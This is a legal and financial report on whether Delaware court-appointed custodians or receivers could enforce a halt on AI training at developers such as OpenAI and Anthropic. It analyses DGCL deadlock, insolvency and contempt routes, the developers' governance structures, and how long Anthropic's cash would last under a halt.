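# Court-Appointed Custodians and Receivers as Enforcers of a Halt at an AI Developer

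## What custodians and receivers are, and why they might enforce a halt

Custodians and receivers are outsiders whom a court puts in charge of a company, or of part of its affairs, when the people who normally run it cannot or will not do so properly. Most of the large American AI developers are corporations formed under Delaware law, and Delaware's Court of Chancery handles corporate disputes. The court sits without a jury and can order a company to do something or to stop doing it. It appoints custodians and receivers under the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) and under older powers of its own. The applicants are usually feuding owners or unpaid creditors. No custodian or receiver is known to have stopped an AI developer from training its models.

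### The problem an officer would solve

Suppose a developer promises in its charter to stop training models above a certain size if they fail a safety test. A model fails, and the directors carry on. Someone with the right to sue wins a court order that the company keep its promise. The executives still hold the passwords, and the engineers can still start a training run. If they disobey the order, they are in contempt of court, and the judge can fine or jail them. But the judge has to find out first, and the threat of punishment leaves the same people in control of the machines. A court-appointed custodian or receiver would replace or override them.

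In this report, a halt is a developer's legal obligation to stop a specified activity, such as training above a stated scale. A freeze is the technical state that carries out the halt, in which the specified computing jobs have stopped and nobody can restart them without permission. A judge can create a halt by signing an order, but a freeze requires someone who can log in to the computing systems or enter the data centre.

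Developers' actual promises are looser than the one in the example. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent that controls a for-profit company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' money, when they decide safety and security questions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) rates this duty the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won from the company. A safety committee of the parent can also require measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". No clause of the memorandum mentions a training run, but a lawyer could argue that the committee may stop one, because it oversees safety in model development and has an approval right over the for-profit's safety-related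 actions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' interests, the interests of the people it affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long run. A judge would struggle to determine from that wording when training has to stop. Experts interviewed for Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the arrangements left the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when the public benefit gets expensive.

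A halt would be very expensive for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the whole filing and puts the company's commitments for compute (the chips, data centres, power and cloud contracts on which models run) at roughly $800 billion. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A trust of financially disinterested people can elect a majority of the company's board, but on his reading the founders and employees together can overrule it. A custodian or receiver would answer to the judge, and the founders could not vote him out.

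### What the two officers are

The board of directors normally runs a Delaware company. *Delaware Custodians, Receivers and Trustees (Oh My!)* (Stuhlmiller, 2022) describes a custodian or receiver as a third party who acts for the company on the court's authority, usually for a limited time and with defined tasks. The two terms are used inconsistently, both by lawyers and in the statute. In common usage, a custodian takes over a solvent company, and a receiver takes over one that has dissolved or cannot pay its debts. But a court can also appoint a receiver for a solvent company that disobeys a court order, which matters a good deal for a halt. "Court officer" here means either a custodian or a receiver.

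The officer's power depends on the order that appoints him, and Stuhlmiller's examples vary widely. In *Giuricich v. Emtrol*, the officer was appointed to break ties on a divided board and otherwise stay out of daily business. In *Krafft-Murphy*, people with asbestos claims obtained a receiver for a dissolved company just to get at its insurance policies. In the TransPerfect case, the officer could sell the entire company. None of these officers was appointed to shut down a company's main activity over the objections of a united board. Still, a court with this much freedom to define the officer's role could at least write an order about computing jobs.

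An officer can also take title to the company's property, which an ordinary inspector cannot. Section 292 of the Delaware Code's *Insolvency; Receivers and Trustees* gives a receiver title to everything the corporation owns, wherever it is, except real estate outside Delaware. A custodian appointed under section 226 has the same powers and title as a receiver. So a developer's chips would pass to the officer, along with (in principle) its rights under cloud contracts, but a data centre building it owned in Texas would not. A receiver who serves only while a lawsuit is pending does not get this title.

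According to Stuhlmiller, the court may let the officer instruct the company's executives and hire outside advisers, and it often requires him to report regularly. The parties usually cover the costs, or the money comes from selling company assets. The court's rules require a receiver to live in Delaware, but the judge can waive that requirement, and would probably have to in order to appoint someone familiar with training clusters.

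### Four routes to an appointment

Section 226 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) is mainly for deadlock, a division among directors or stockholders that prevents a necessary vote. Section 291 deals with insolvency, and Section 322 with disobedience of court orders. Delaware judges have also long held that a court of equity has a general power, separate from the DGCL, to appoint a receiver in a sufficiently serious emergency, even for a solvent company.

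| Route | Who may ask | Ground | Officer's default task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 226 | Any stockholder | Stockholders cannot elect new directors; or a deadlocked board threatens the business with irreparable injury and the stockholders cannot end the deadlock; or the company has abandoned its business | Continue the business, unless the court orders otherwise; wind it up if the company has abandoned it |
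| Section 291 | Any creditor or stockholder | The company is insolvent | Take charge of the assets and business, and collect what others owe the company |
| Section 322 | The section names nobody; in practice, the party that won the order | The company failed to obey a Delaware court's order in time | None in the section; the appointing order sets it |
| General equitable power | A party with a claim in court, usually a stockholder or creditor | Fraud, gross mismanagement or a similar emergency that threatens great loss | None fixed; usually to protect the company and its assets |

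Proving a ground does not entitle an applicant to an appointment. Stuhlmiller writes that the decision is always at the court's discretion and that the applicant may carry a heavy burden. He also thinks courts will probably be unwilling to appoint anyone while a corporation is operating smoothly. This is a problem for enforcing a halt, because a developer that trains in breach of its own charter may be operating smoothly, with a united board and plenty of cash, and so be neither deadlocked nor insolvent. Section 322 fits such a company best because its ground is the disobedience itself.

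However, the order has to come from a Delaware court, because section 322 covers an order of "any court of this State". OpenAI and California agreed that disputes over their memorandum would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If OpenAI defied that court, the defiance would not by itself satisfy section 322, and somebody would first have to obtain an order in Delaware.

### What a halt could cover

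An officer could not carry out an order to "stop the AI," because a developer's machines do several different kinds of work. One is training, which produces or changes a model. The software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from what the developer wanted, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. It repeats this an enormous number of times across thousands of chips, periodically saving a copy of the weights. Engineers can resume an interrupted run from the last copy, so an officer who cuts the power erases only the work done since then.

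Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights. Most of what customers pay for is inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can do it, so an officer who stops all training has not taken any existing model out of use.

A developer is also a heavy user of its own models. Its staff use them to write software, run experiments, grade the output of other models and produce examples for the next round of training. This is technically inference, but it may help produce a better model. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A halt that covered only large training runs would allow research on the next model to continue, so the developer could resume training from a better position when the order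 lapsed.

An order might forbid training above a certain amount of computation, all training, or training together with internal research use. It could also stop inference for customers. Narrower orders are easier to ask a judge for because the company keeps its income. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, and most of that could in principle continue under a halt on training alone. But narrower orders are harder to enforce, because much the same chips can do both training and inference, and some training methods involve a great deal of inference. In these methods, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the software then adjusts the weights. A court-appointed officer who has to leave inference running needs some way to tell permitted jobs from forbidden ones, while an officer enforcing a halt on everything can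 turn the machines off.

### Which developers Delaware can reach

A company's state of incorporation is its legal home, even if nobody works there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, but the state of incorporation determines whether the Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian or receiver over the whole corporation under the DGCL.

In late 2026 four of the five best-known American developers are within the statute's reach:

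- **OpenAI.** The parent is a Delaware nonprofit corporation, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), and the for-profit beneath it has a Delaware charter too.
- **Anthropic.** Its share filing of October 2026 gives Delaware. Once the shares trade, anyone who buys one with voting rights or without is a stockholder, and section 226 is open to "any stockholder".
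- **Google.** The parent company is Alphabet, and Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to June, gives Delaware.
- **Meta.** Reuters' *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025) relayed a newspaper report that the company was discussing a move. It was still a Delaware corporation on 19 October 2026, the date of Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), and it planned to file a revised charter there.

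The fifth is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It was a Nevada corporation when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, signed the *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) in January. SpaceX had bought it by early February, as Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026) reported. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). Delaware's court has very little power over xAI. If a company from another state disobeys a Delaware order, section 322 allows a receiver only for its assets inside Delaware, and xAI built its best-known data centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

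A court-appointed officer may not easily control the machines of a developer on the list, because the corporation at the top of the group may not own them. A lawyer for OpenAI OpCo, LLC signed the California memorandum on the parent's behalf, and an LLC (a limited liability company) comes under a different Delaware statute. An officer placed over a parent corporation would hold its shares or other interests in the companies below, and might have to use them to replace those companies' managers before he could give orders about chips.

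A company can also move its legal home out of Delaware. Dell asked its stockholders in June 2026 to approve a move from Delaware to Texas, and 97% of the vote was in favour (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*). A developer that expected a court to appoint a custodian or receiver would have a reason to do the same, unless its charter or a court order prevented it.

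### What would have to be true

For an officer to enforce a halt at one of the Delaware developers, four claims must all hold:

1. An appointment is available. Somebody with the right to apply can prove one of the grounds, and the court is willing to act on it.
2. The officer may lawfully stop the work, even though a custodian's default duty is to continue the business.
3. He can stop it in practice, on machines that may belong to a cloud company and with the help of engineers who may not want to give it.
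4. He can keep it stopped for as long as the halt lasts, though staff can resign and copies of the weights can travel.

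## When a custodian can be appointed under section 226

A court can appoint a custodian under section 226 when the stockholders are deadlocked, the directors are deadlocked, or the business has been abandoned. Breaking a promise to stop training is not a ground for appointment. Most of the cases involve feuding owners or defunct shell companies, so they are a poor guide to how a court would treat an AI developer.

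### Who may apply

Under section 226 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, only a stockholder can apply for a custodian. A director who owns no shares can ask the Court of Chancery to order an overdue annual meeting (section 211) or to decide who validly holds a board seat (section 225), but cannot ask for a custodian. An employee or a state attorney general cannot ask for one either, unless they own stock.

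Section 226 sets no minimum holding, so plenty of people could apply at Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock in the company's plans. The public can buy one class, and Amazon and Google hold another, which has almost no votes. The founders, the employees and the trust that elects most of the directors each get a separate class. Someone who wanted a halt could probably find a willing applicant or buy a share, but proving a ground for appointment is much harder.

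### Stockholders who cannot elect directors

The first ground deals with stockholder deadlock. Directors whose terms have expired stay in office until someone replaces them, so if the stockholders split evenly at every election, the old board can stay indefinitely.

The leading case is *Giuricich v. Emtrol* (1982). Two managers of Emtrol, a maker of air pollution equipment, owned half its stock, and a company called Continental controlled the other half. Continental had kept control of the board from when it owned 80% of the stock. In 1979 the majority directors enlarged the board from five seats to seven and gave the new seats to relatives of Continental's representatives. At a stockholders' meeting in April 1981 no candidate got more than half the votes, so the existing directors stayed. The trial judge refused to appoint a custodian, because neither Emtrol nor the two managers had suffered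 any apparent injury.

Chief Justice Herrmann of the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. The second ground in section 226 mentions irreparable injury and the first does not, and he would not add a condition that the legislature had left out. Before 1967, stockholders usually had to go through two failed annual elections before they could ask for help, and then they could ask only for a receiver, which they had almost no chance of getting if the company was solvent. Herrmann thought the 1967 revision was meant to make relief easier to get. Judges still have discretion under the statute, but in Herrmann's view the judge had abused it by leaving the owners of half the company in a permanent minority.

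In *Bentas v. Haseotes* (2000), a Delaware Court of Chancery case, stockholders elected some directors but not others. Four siblings each owned a quarter of the voting stock of Cumberland Farms, a chain of convenience stores and gas stations, and were split two against two. At a court-ordered meeting, all four voted for the two siblings on one side. The other two received four of the eight votes and needed five. They remained on the board as "holdover" directors, as they had for three years, and could block any decision by voting against it or by staying away to prevent a quorum. Vice Chancellor Jacobs called this "negative control" and decided that it justified a custodian, although both sides agreed that the company was profitable. He found it hard to imagine a court stepping in where stockholders had validly elected enough directors for a quorum, except perhaps where the company's rules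 required more votes than a quorum could supply.

Both companies had a few owners who were evenly divided, and candidates at both needed a majority to win. Delaware's default rule for stock corporations is a plurality, so the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. A company can adopt a stricter rule, but under the default, an election among millions of traded shares would fail only in an exact tie. This ground is therefore very unlikely to arise at a large AI developer.

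### Directors who cannot agree

The second ground is more promising, because a dispute about whether to pause training would probably start in the boardroom. It has three elements, which the Delaware Business Court Insider (2017) sets out in its account of *Kleinberg v. Aharon*:

1. The directors are so divided about managing the company that the board cannot get the vote it needs to act.
2. The business is suffering irreparable injury because of the deadlock, or is threatened with it.
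3. The stockholders cannot end the division by voting.

*Kleinberg* concerned a sewage-processing technology company that was running out of money. Its founder and chief executive, Refael Aharon, had fallen out with the investors over a joint venture and their wish to hire someone else to run the company. He feared they would oust him, so he put his brother-in-law in a vacant board seat, which split the board three to three. The stockholders could not break the tie because a voting agreement fixed who could fill each seat. Vice Chancellor Laster found all three elements and appointed a custodian with limited powers to sit as a director.

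Aharon argued that his opponents manufactured the deadlock in bad faith. The judge rejected this because they had real disagreements with him about the company's direction. A court might refuse to appoint a custodian if directors staged a tie just to get one.

A custodian is harder to get before trial. In December 2014 the Court of Chancery refused to appoint an interim custodian for TransPerfect, a translation company, even though its two directors and its stockholders were deadlocked. Elizabeth Elting, the co-owner who requested the appointment, had to show the usual elements and also that the company urgently needed a custodian for its immediate protection. The court did not order the appointment of a custodian to sell the company until August 2015, after a six-day trial that Justice Seitz describes in *Shawe and Shawe v. Elting*. An AI developer could finish a training run in that time,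 and a stockholder trying to halt the run would then get a custodian only after the model had been trained.

A petitioner who goes to trial may still not get a custodian. In *Millien v. Popescu* (2014), the judge would have refused to appoint one even if he had found a deadlock, because the trouble was one director's stubbornness. A safety-minded director who votes against every training run could look similarly stubborn, especially if the test results are ambiguous.

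The injury element is a bigger problem, because the threatened injury must be to the corporation's business. A stockholder who fears that the next model will help someone make a biological weapon is mainly describing injury to other people. The stockholder could still argue that a disaster would ruin the company through lawsuits and regulation and, at a public benefit corporation, that the stated public benefit is part of the business. But a judge would have to accept a forecast about a model that does not exist yet, and the opposing directors would offer their own.

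Injury from not training is much easier to prove than injury from training. A lawyer could show a judge Anthropic's large compute contracts and its competitors' latest models. The second ground was designed to get deadlocked companies operating again, so at an AI developer it would tend to favour whoever wants to train.

### An abandoned business

The third ground covers a company that has given up its business but has not begun, within a reasonable time, to wind itself up. *In re Forum Mobile, Inc* (Laster, 2022) dealt with a company that had at different times sold ink products, toner cartridges and mobile phone services, but had no business by 2022. Delaware had declared it void in 2014 for failing to file annual reports or pay its taxes, but its shares still traded. Synergy, a stockholder, wanted its president made custodian so that he could revive the shell and merge a private company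 into it, which would give that company a listing without the usual process for going public.

Laster refused, reasoning that section 226 allows a custodian for an abandoned business only to wind the company up, not to revive it.

The abandonment ground could not bring about a halt, because a company that trains models in breach of a promise has not abandoned its business. If a halt lasted for years, however, a stockholder might claim that the developer had abandoned its business and ask the court to have its assets sold.

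The claim would be weak if the halt covered only training, because the developer would still be running its existing models for customers and could be making a lot of money from them. Laster cites a 2008 decision about Seneca Investments in which the court refused to order a dissolution because the business had not been abandoned, and described its power in this area as narrow.

A halt that also stopped inference would come closer to abandonment, but a developer that kept its staff, paid its taxes, guarded its model weights and had a written condition for restarting would still look like it was waiting to resume. Forum Mobile itself once resumed business after a period of inactivity. Under an earlier name, it reported in 2004 that it had ceased operations and expected to stay inactive until it found financing, and in January 2005 it bought a toner business. The risk of a court finding abandonment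 would be greater for a developer that had no stated condition for restarting and had lost most of its engineers.

If the stockholder won, the custodian would have to liquidate the company and sell its chips and model weights, possibly to a rival with no obligation to pause. So the drafter of a long halt has some reason to specify when the business may resume and to keep part of it running in the meantime.

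### Who chooses the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

The second ground fails if the stockholders can end a boardroom division by voting, so it matters who elects and removes directors.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent holds a special class of shares, Class N, in the for-profit company. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the parent's board has the sole power to appoint the for-profit's directors for as long as the parent keeps those shares. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum leaves open whether anyone else can, because it applies the word "sole" only to appointment. Not For Private Gain described these powers in the same terms in September 2026. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, however, mostly the same people sat on both boards. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* calls the two boards virtually identical and adds that the nonprofit's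 directors largely defer to Sam Altman, the chief executive.

Anthropic splits the election of its directors between two holders. One is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds Class T stock. When Anthropic created this stock, the Trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under the share filing of October 2026, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

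The seven co-founders control the remaining seats through a company of their own, which gets a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Anthropic planned to issue that share immediately before completing its initial public offering. In *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, Barmann (2026) expected the offering on 19 November.

The plan also makes a deadlock among stockholders very unlikely. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the public's Class A shares. If 60% of the Class A votes go to one candidate and 40% to another, the Class F votes divide the same way and the first candidate wins. The Class F share disappears once the number of the seven founders still at their company has stayed below three for 90 days.

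The Trust cannot order a halt itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and elect directors who would stop the training.

### The directors split evenly over whether to pause

Suppose a developer's charter requires a pause if a model fails a certain safety test, and the board splits three to three on whether the model failed. A tie prevents the next large run if executives need board approval for each one, but it lets a current run continue if the board must vote to stop it.

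In both situations the directors are deadlocked. If training continues, a stockholder who wants the pause would apply to the court and would have to prove that training threatens the business with irreparable injury. If training has stopped, the applicant would be a stockholder who wants it to resume, with bills for unused compute as evidence. A deadlock custodian could therefore end a pause as well as enforce one. In *Bentas*, the Delaware Court of Chancery told the custodian to vote for whatever he thought best for the corporation and its stockholders collectively. An honest custodian with the same instructions at an AI developer might well vote to train.

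The third element could be satisfied at OpenAI. The for-profit's directors answer to the nonprofit's board, and if the same people sit on both boards, a tie on one will probably be a tie on the other. The nonprofit's board could not then agree on which of the for-profit's directors to remove, so nobody with the votes could end the division. The voting agreement in *Kleinberg* had a similar effect. An investor with shares in the for-profit could then apply for a custodian there. The appointment would not resolve the tie on the nonprofit's board, which could later appoint new directors to the for-profit if its members agreed.

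Section 226(c) requires anyone who seeks a custodian for a charitable nonstock corporation to send the Delaware Attorney General a copy of the application within a week of filing it. A nonstock corporation has a governing body but no shares. The parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, seems to be one, because its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, is for a "non-stock corporation". OpenAI (2017) included the certificate in its California charity papers. The for-profit below the parent has stock, so an application for a custodian there would not require this notice.

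The copy notifies the Attorney General but does not give her a veto. Her office negotiated safety commitments from OpenAI in 2025, so she would presumably want to be heard. It is less clear who could file the application, since the Foundation has no stockholders. Elsewhere the DGCL treats members of a nonstock corporation as equivalent to stockholders. If the Foundation has no members other than its directors, only a director may be able to apply.

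An even split is less likely at Anthropic, whose board had seven seats before the share sale, because seven directors cannot tie if all of them vote. An absence or abstention could still produce a tie, but the Trust could end it by replacing one of the directors it had elected, and a judge would want to know why it had not done so.

The trustees might themselves split two to two, since only four of their five seats were filled in October 2026. Under Delaware's section 217, if stock is held in the names of several trustees who divide evenly over how to vote it, any of them can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint one more person to vote with them, unless the trust's documents provide otherwise. A judge would probably prefer this to appointing a custodian over the whole company, because it is a much smaller intervention.

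### One holder can replace the board

Under the second ground, a court can appoint a custodian only if the stockholders cannot end the division among the directors. If one stockholder has the votes to replace enough directors to end it, the third element fails, however divided the board is.

If the controlling holder wants the pause to continue, it can remove the directors who want to train, and the new board can tell the executives to stop. The holder does not need a custodian for this, although it may need a court if the ousted directors refuse to leave. Any stockholder or director can then ask the Court of Chancery under section 225 to decide who validly holds office. That decision settles who sits on the board but does not put anyone in charge of the computers.

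If the controlling stockholder wants to train, it can replace the directors who object. The new board then votes unanimously to break the pause, and a custodian has no division to resolve.

Anthropic has no single holder with this much power. The Trust can change the majority of the board, and the founders normally fill the other seats. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees might not replace directors who had voted to train. Leaving those directors in place would not be a deadlock either.

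### A majority votes to break the pause

In the most important case, a model fails the test, the charter requires a pause, and the board votes four to three to continue. Even if the three dissenters are right about the charter, none of the grounds in section 226 applies. The stockholders elected the directors in the ordinary way, the board is not deadlocked because it reached the majority it needed, and the company has not abandoned its business.

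The plaintiffs in *Bentas* wanted the custodian to step in whenever the four directors failed to agree unanimously, as the custodian in *Giuricich* could. Vice Chancellor Jacobs rejected this in a footnote, because three votes to one would normally decide a matter. "A lack of unanimity is not a deadlock," he wrote. He worried that a dissenting director would otherwise appeal to the custodian about everything, and that the custodian and a single director could together block the rest of the board. This rule is sensible for a convenience store chain, but at an AI developer it means that a determined majority can break a pause without giving anyone a ground for appointing a custodian.

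The dissenters could try to create a deadlock. If they boycotted the next meeting, the other four of the seven directors would normally still be a quorum. If they resigned, section 223 would usually let the remaining directors fill their seats. Where particular stockholders elect particular seats, the remaining directors of the same class could usually fill them. Neither tactic stops the majority from acting, and a judge who suspected a manufactured deadlock could refuse to appoint a custodian.

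A company could set a higher voting threshold in its charter, for example by requiring six of seven directors to approve any training run above a stated size. A vote of four to three in favor would then fail. Anthropic has used a high threshold for another purpose. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version of the charter, reports that the company could not change the Trust's rights without the approval of at least 75% of the board, or six directors on a board of seven.

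A supermajority rule for training would make a breach harder to disguise as an ordinary business decision. It would also let a minority stop the board from approving a run, and stockholders who want to train could then cite the deadlock and apply for a custodian themselves. A custodian who could only break ties would be of little use if the executives started the run without the six votes, because the problem would be their disobedience rather than a deadlock.

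Among the neighbouring provisions, section 225(c) comes closest to a remedy against a majority that misbehaves. It lets the Court of Chancery remove a director whom a court has convicted of a felony connected with the job or found to have breached the duty of loyalty. The judge must also find that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm to the corporation. A stockholder would need to win one lawsuit before starting another, and directors who sincerely thought the model was safe would have a good defence. Even a successful case would only remove directors, one judgment at a time, and training would continue in the meantime.

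The only option left to the dissenters' allies is to sue over the broken promise itself and ask the judge to order the company to stop. If the company disobeys that order, the court could appoint a receiver under section 322, even if the board is united.

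## Receivers for insolvent companies under section 291, and whether a halt would cause insolvency

A receiver under section 291 takes over an insolvent company, mainly to protect its creditors. A developer that is breaking a promise to stop training probably has plenty of money, so the section is a poor way to start a halt. The section matters more once a halt has begun, because the developer still has to pay for computers it is not allowed to use. If it runs out of money, its creditors can ask the court to appoint a receiver, who would have good reasons to end the halt.

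### What the applicant has to prove

Any creditor or stockholder of an insolvent company can apply for a receiver under section 291 of the Delaware Code, so an unpaid cloud company, a customer waiting for a refund or an engineer owed wages could do so. The receiver takes charge of the company's "assets, estate, effects, business and affairs". He can hire agents, bring and defend lawsuits in the company's name, and do anything necessary or proper that the company could have done itself. The Court of Chancery decides what powers he has and how long he keeps them. As written, these powers would let him stop every training job the company runs.

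Delaware judges recognise two kinds of insolvency, and either will do:

1. Cash-flow insolvency: the company cannot pay its debts as they fall due in the usual course of business.
2. Irretrievable insolvency: the company's liabilities exceed its assets, and it has no reasonable prospect of carrying on successfully despite the shortfall.

The applicant needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases. Judges also apply an "insolvency plus" test, which requires the applicant to show that a receiver would benefit creditors or stockholders, or spare them some harm, and that this outweighs the damage an appointment could do.

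Most of this comes up in *Geneius Biotechnology* (2017), which the National Law Review summarises. Geneius was a start-up developing cell therapies for cancer, and it needed a lot of money for research. Empery, a minority stockholder, disagreed with the founder about how to raise the money. Empery's managing partner left the board, and Empery applied for a receiver.

The court put the company's liabilities at about $605,000. Geneius listed about $893,000 of cash, equipment, lab materials and research agreements, and valued its intellectual property at another $31 million. That valuation came from a report Empery had written before the quarrel. Empery now argued that the property was worth nothing, but offered no valuation to support this. Geneius admitted that it could not pay every invoice, but it could pay the ones that kept the business running and had a payment plan for others. Empery's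 partner had also proposed several ways of raising money while he was a director, which made it hard to argue that the company had no prospects. The court refused to appoint a receiver and held that section 291 is not a way to resolve disputes between stockholders and management over business strategy.

A stockholder who thinks a developer should stop training has that kind of dispute. To get a receiver, he would need clear and convincing evidence that the company is insolvent now or about to be, so a forecast that the next model will ruin it would not be enough. Like Geneius, a large developer could also point to intellectual property that is hard to value but can't easily be dismissed as worthless.

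A smaller developer that runs out of money during a training run is a more plausible target. The receiver would probably stop the run to save the creditors' cash, but he could then sell the half-trained model to a company able to finish it.

### What the receiver would own

Section 292 gives the receiver the corporation's own title to its property, so he gets no better right to anything than the corporation had.

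If the corporation owns its model weights, title to them passes to the receiver wherever the copies are stored, including on rented servers in another state. A court abroad might need persuading to recognise his title. Title also doesn't give him control of every copy. If a former employee has kept one, the receiver can sue to get it back, but he has to find out about it first.

Whether a receiver would acquire a developer's chips depends on who bought them. Anthropic rents most of its computing from cloud companies that own the chips and the buildings. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports capital spending of only $482 million in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports total compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the same six months. A receiver over Anthropic would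 therefore acquire mostly contracts.

The company is changing this with a programme called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside partners will find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the capacity from them. Tully writes that in some cases Anthropic will buy the chips itself. A receiver would get title to the purchased chips but only a right to use the leased ones, probably only while he kept paying rent.

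Some of the leased chips belong to companies that exist only to own them. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, one such company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Forkast puts the total for such arrangements at $71 billion. Lenders in these deals normally take a lien on the chips, which lets them seize and sell the chips if the borrower stops paying. A receiver over Anthropic would have no title to the chips, and his rights under the lease would be worth little if Anthropic stopped paying rent and the lenders seized the chips.

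A data centre building outside Delaware would stay in the corporation's name, but the receiver would still be in charge of the corporation's business and so could probably direct how the corporation uses the building. The receiver might need a local court's help against anyone who resisted.

Someone trying to stop a training run in progress would probably need an interim receiver, appointed while the lawsuit is pending. An interim receiver gets no title to the property, so he would have to rely entirely on the powers in his appointing order, and a cloud company that received his instructions would want to read that order closely. Even with those powers, a receiver might not be able to control the chips in practice.

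### How long Anthropic could afford a halt

Anthropic's 2026 share filing makes it possible to estimate how soon a halt would lead to insolvency. The estimate below depends on cash, compute payments, other costs and revenue. It assumes the halt began on 1 October 2026, because the filing reports payments due in the 12 months from that date.

Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at 30 June, by Tully's account of the first version of the filing. Mowshowitz puts it at $131 billion, but this report uses the lower figure. The company went public in November, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion. The figures in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) imply that the company was selling about 97% of the shares on offer and existing stockholders the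 rest, so the company's part would be about $79 billion before fees. That would bring its cash and short-term investments to about $201 billion, assuming they did not otherwise change much after June. This total excludes a separate $26 billion placement of shares planned alongside the offering.

Compute payments are the largest cost. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion was due in the first 12 months and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, $380.9 billion is due over the 39 months after the first year, an average of about $9.8 billion a month. Payments probably start below that average and rise, which would make the cash last somewhat longer than even payments would.

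The calculation uses an estimate of $15 billion a year for payroll and all other costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so its operating costs were about $16.98 billion, or $8.03 billion after subtracting $8.95 billion for compute. Tully reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes non-cash items such as stock pay and implies that those items came to about $2.3 billion. Subtracting them leaves $5.7 billion for six months, or about $11.4 billion a year. The estimate is higher because the company is growing quickly.

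*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized. The calculation assumes that revenue stays at that rate if only training stops, and falls to zero if all the computers stop.

Finally, it assumes that Anthropic raises no new money, cancels no contracts and pays every bill on time. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

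| Step | All compute frozen | Only training frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 201 | 201 |
| Revenue in the first year | 0 | 67.8 |
| Compute payments in the first year | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Payroll and other costs in the first year | 15 | 15 |
| Cash left after one year | 115.3 | 183.1 |
| Net monthly outflow after that | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Cash runs out after | about 22 months | about 46 months |
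| The same without the share sale | about 15 months | about 31 months |

Anthropic would run out of money around August 2028 if a halt froze everything, and about August 2030 if it froze only training. The company has raised so much money that a one-year halt would not bankrupt it in either case. The usual objection that a halt would kill the business becomes persuasive only after a year or two.

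The estimate for a full freeze may be somewhat optimistic. In June customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had not yet delivered (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and some of them would want compensation. Emergency funding from investors would also be harder to get. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026), up to $15 billion of further financing from Amazon arrives as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Up to $20 billion more from Google depends partly on revenue targets, which Anthropic would miss if it had no revenue.

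However, Anthropic could end some contracts early. It agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. After minimum periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) counts $213.8 billion of the company's total commitments as conditional or open to termination, but only about $4.3 billion of that falls in the first year. Cancelling contracts would therefore help most in a long halt.

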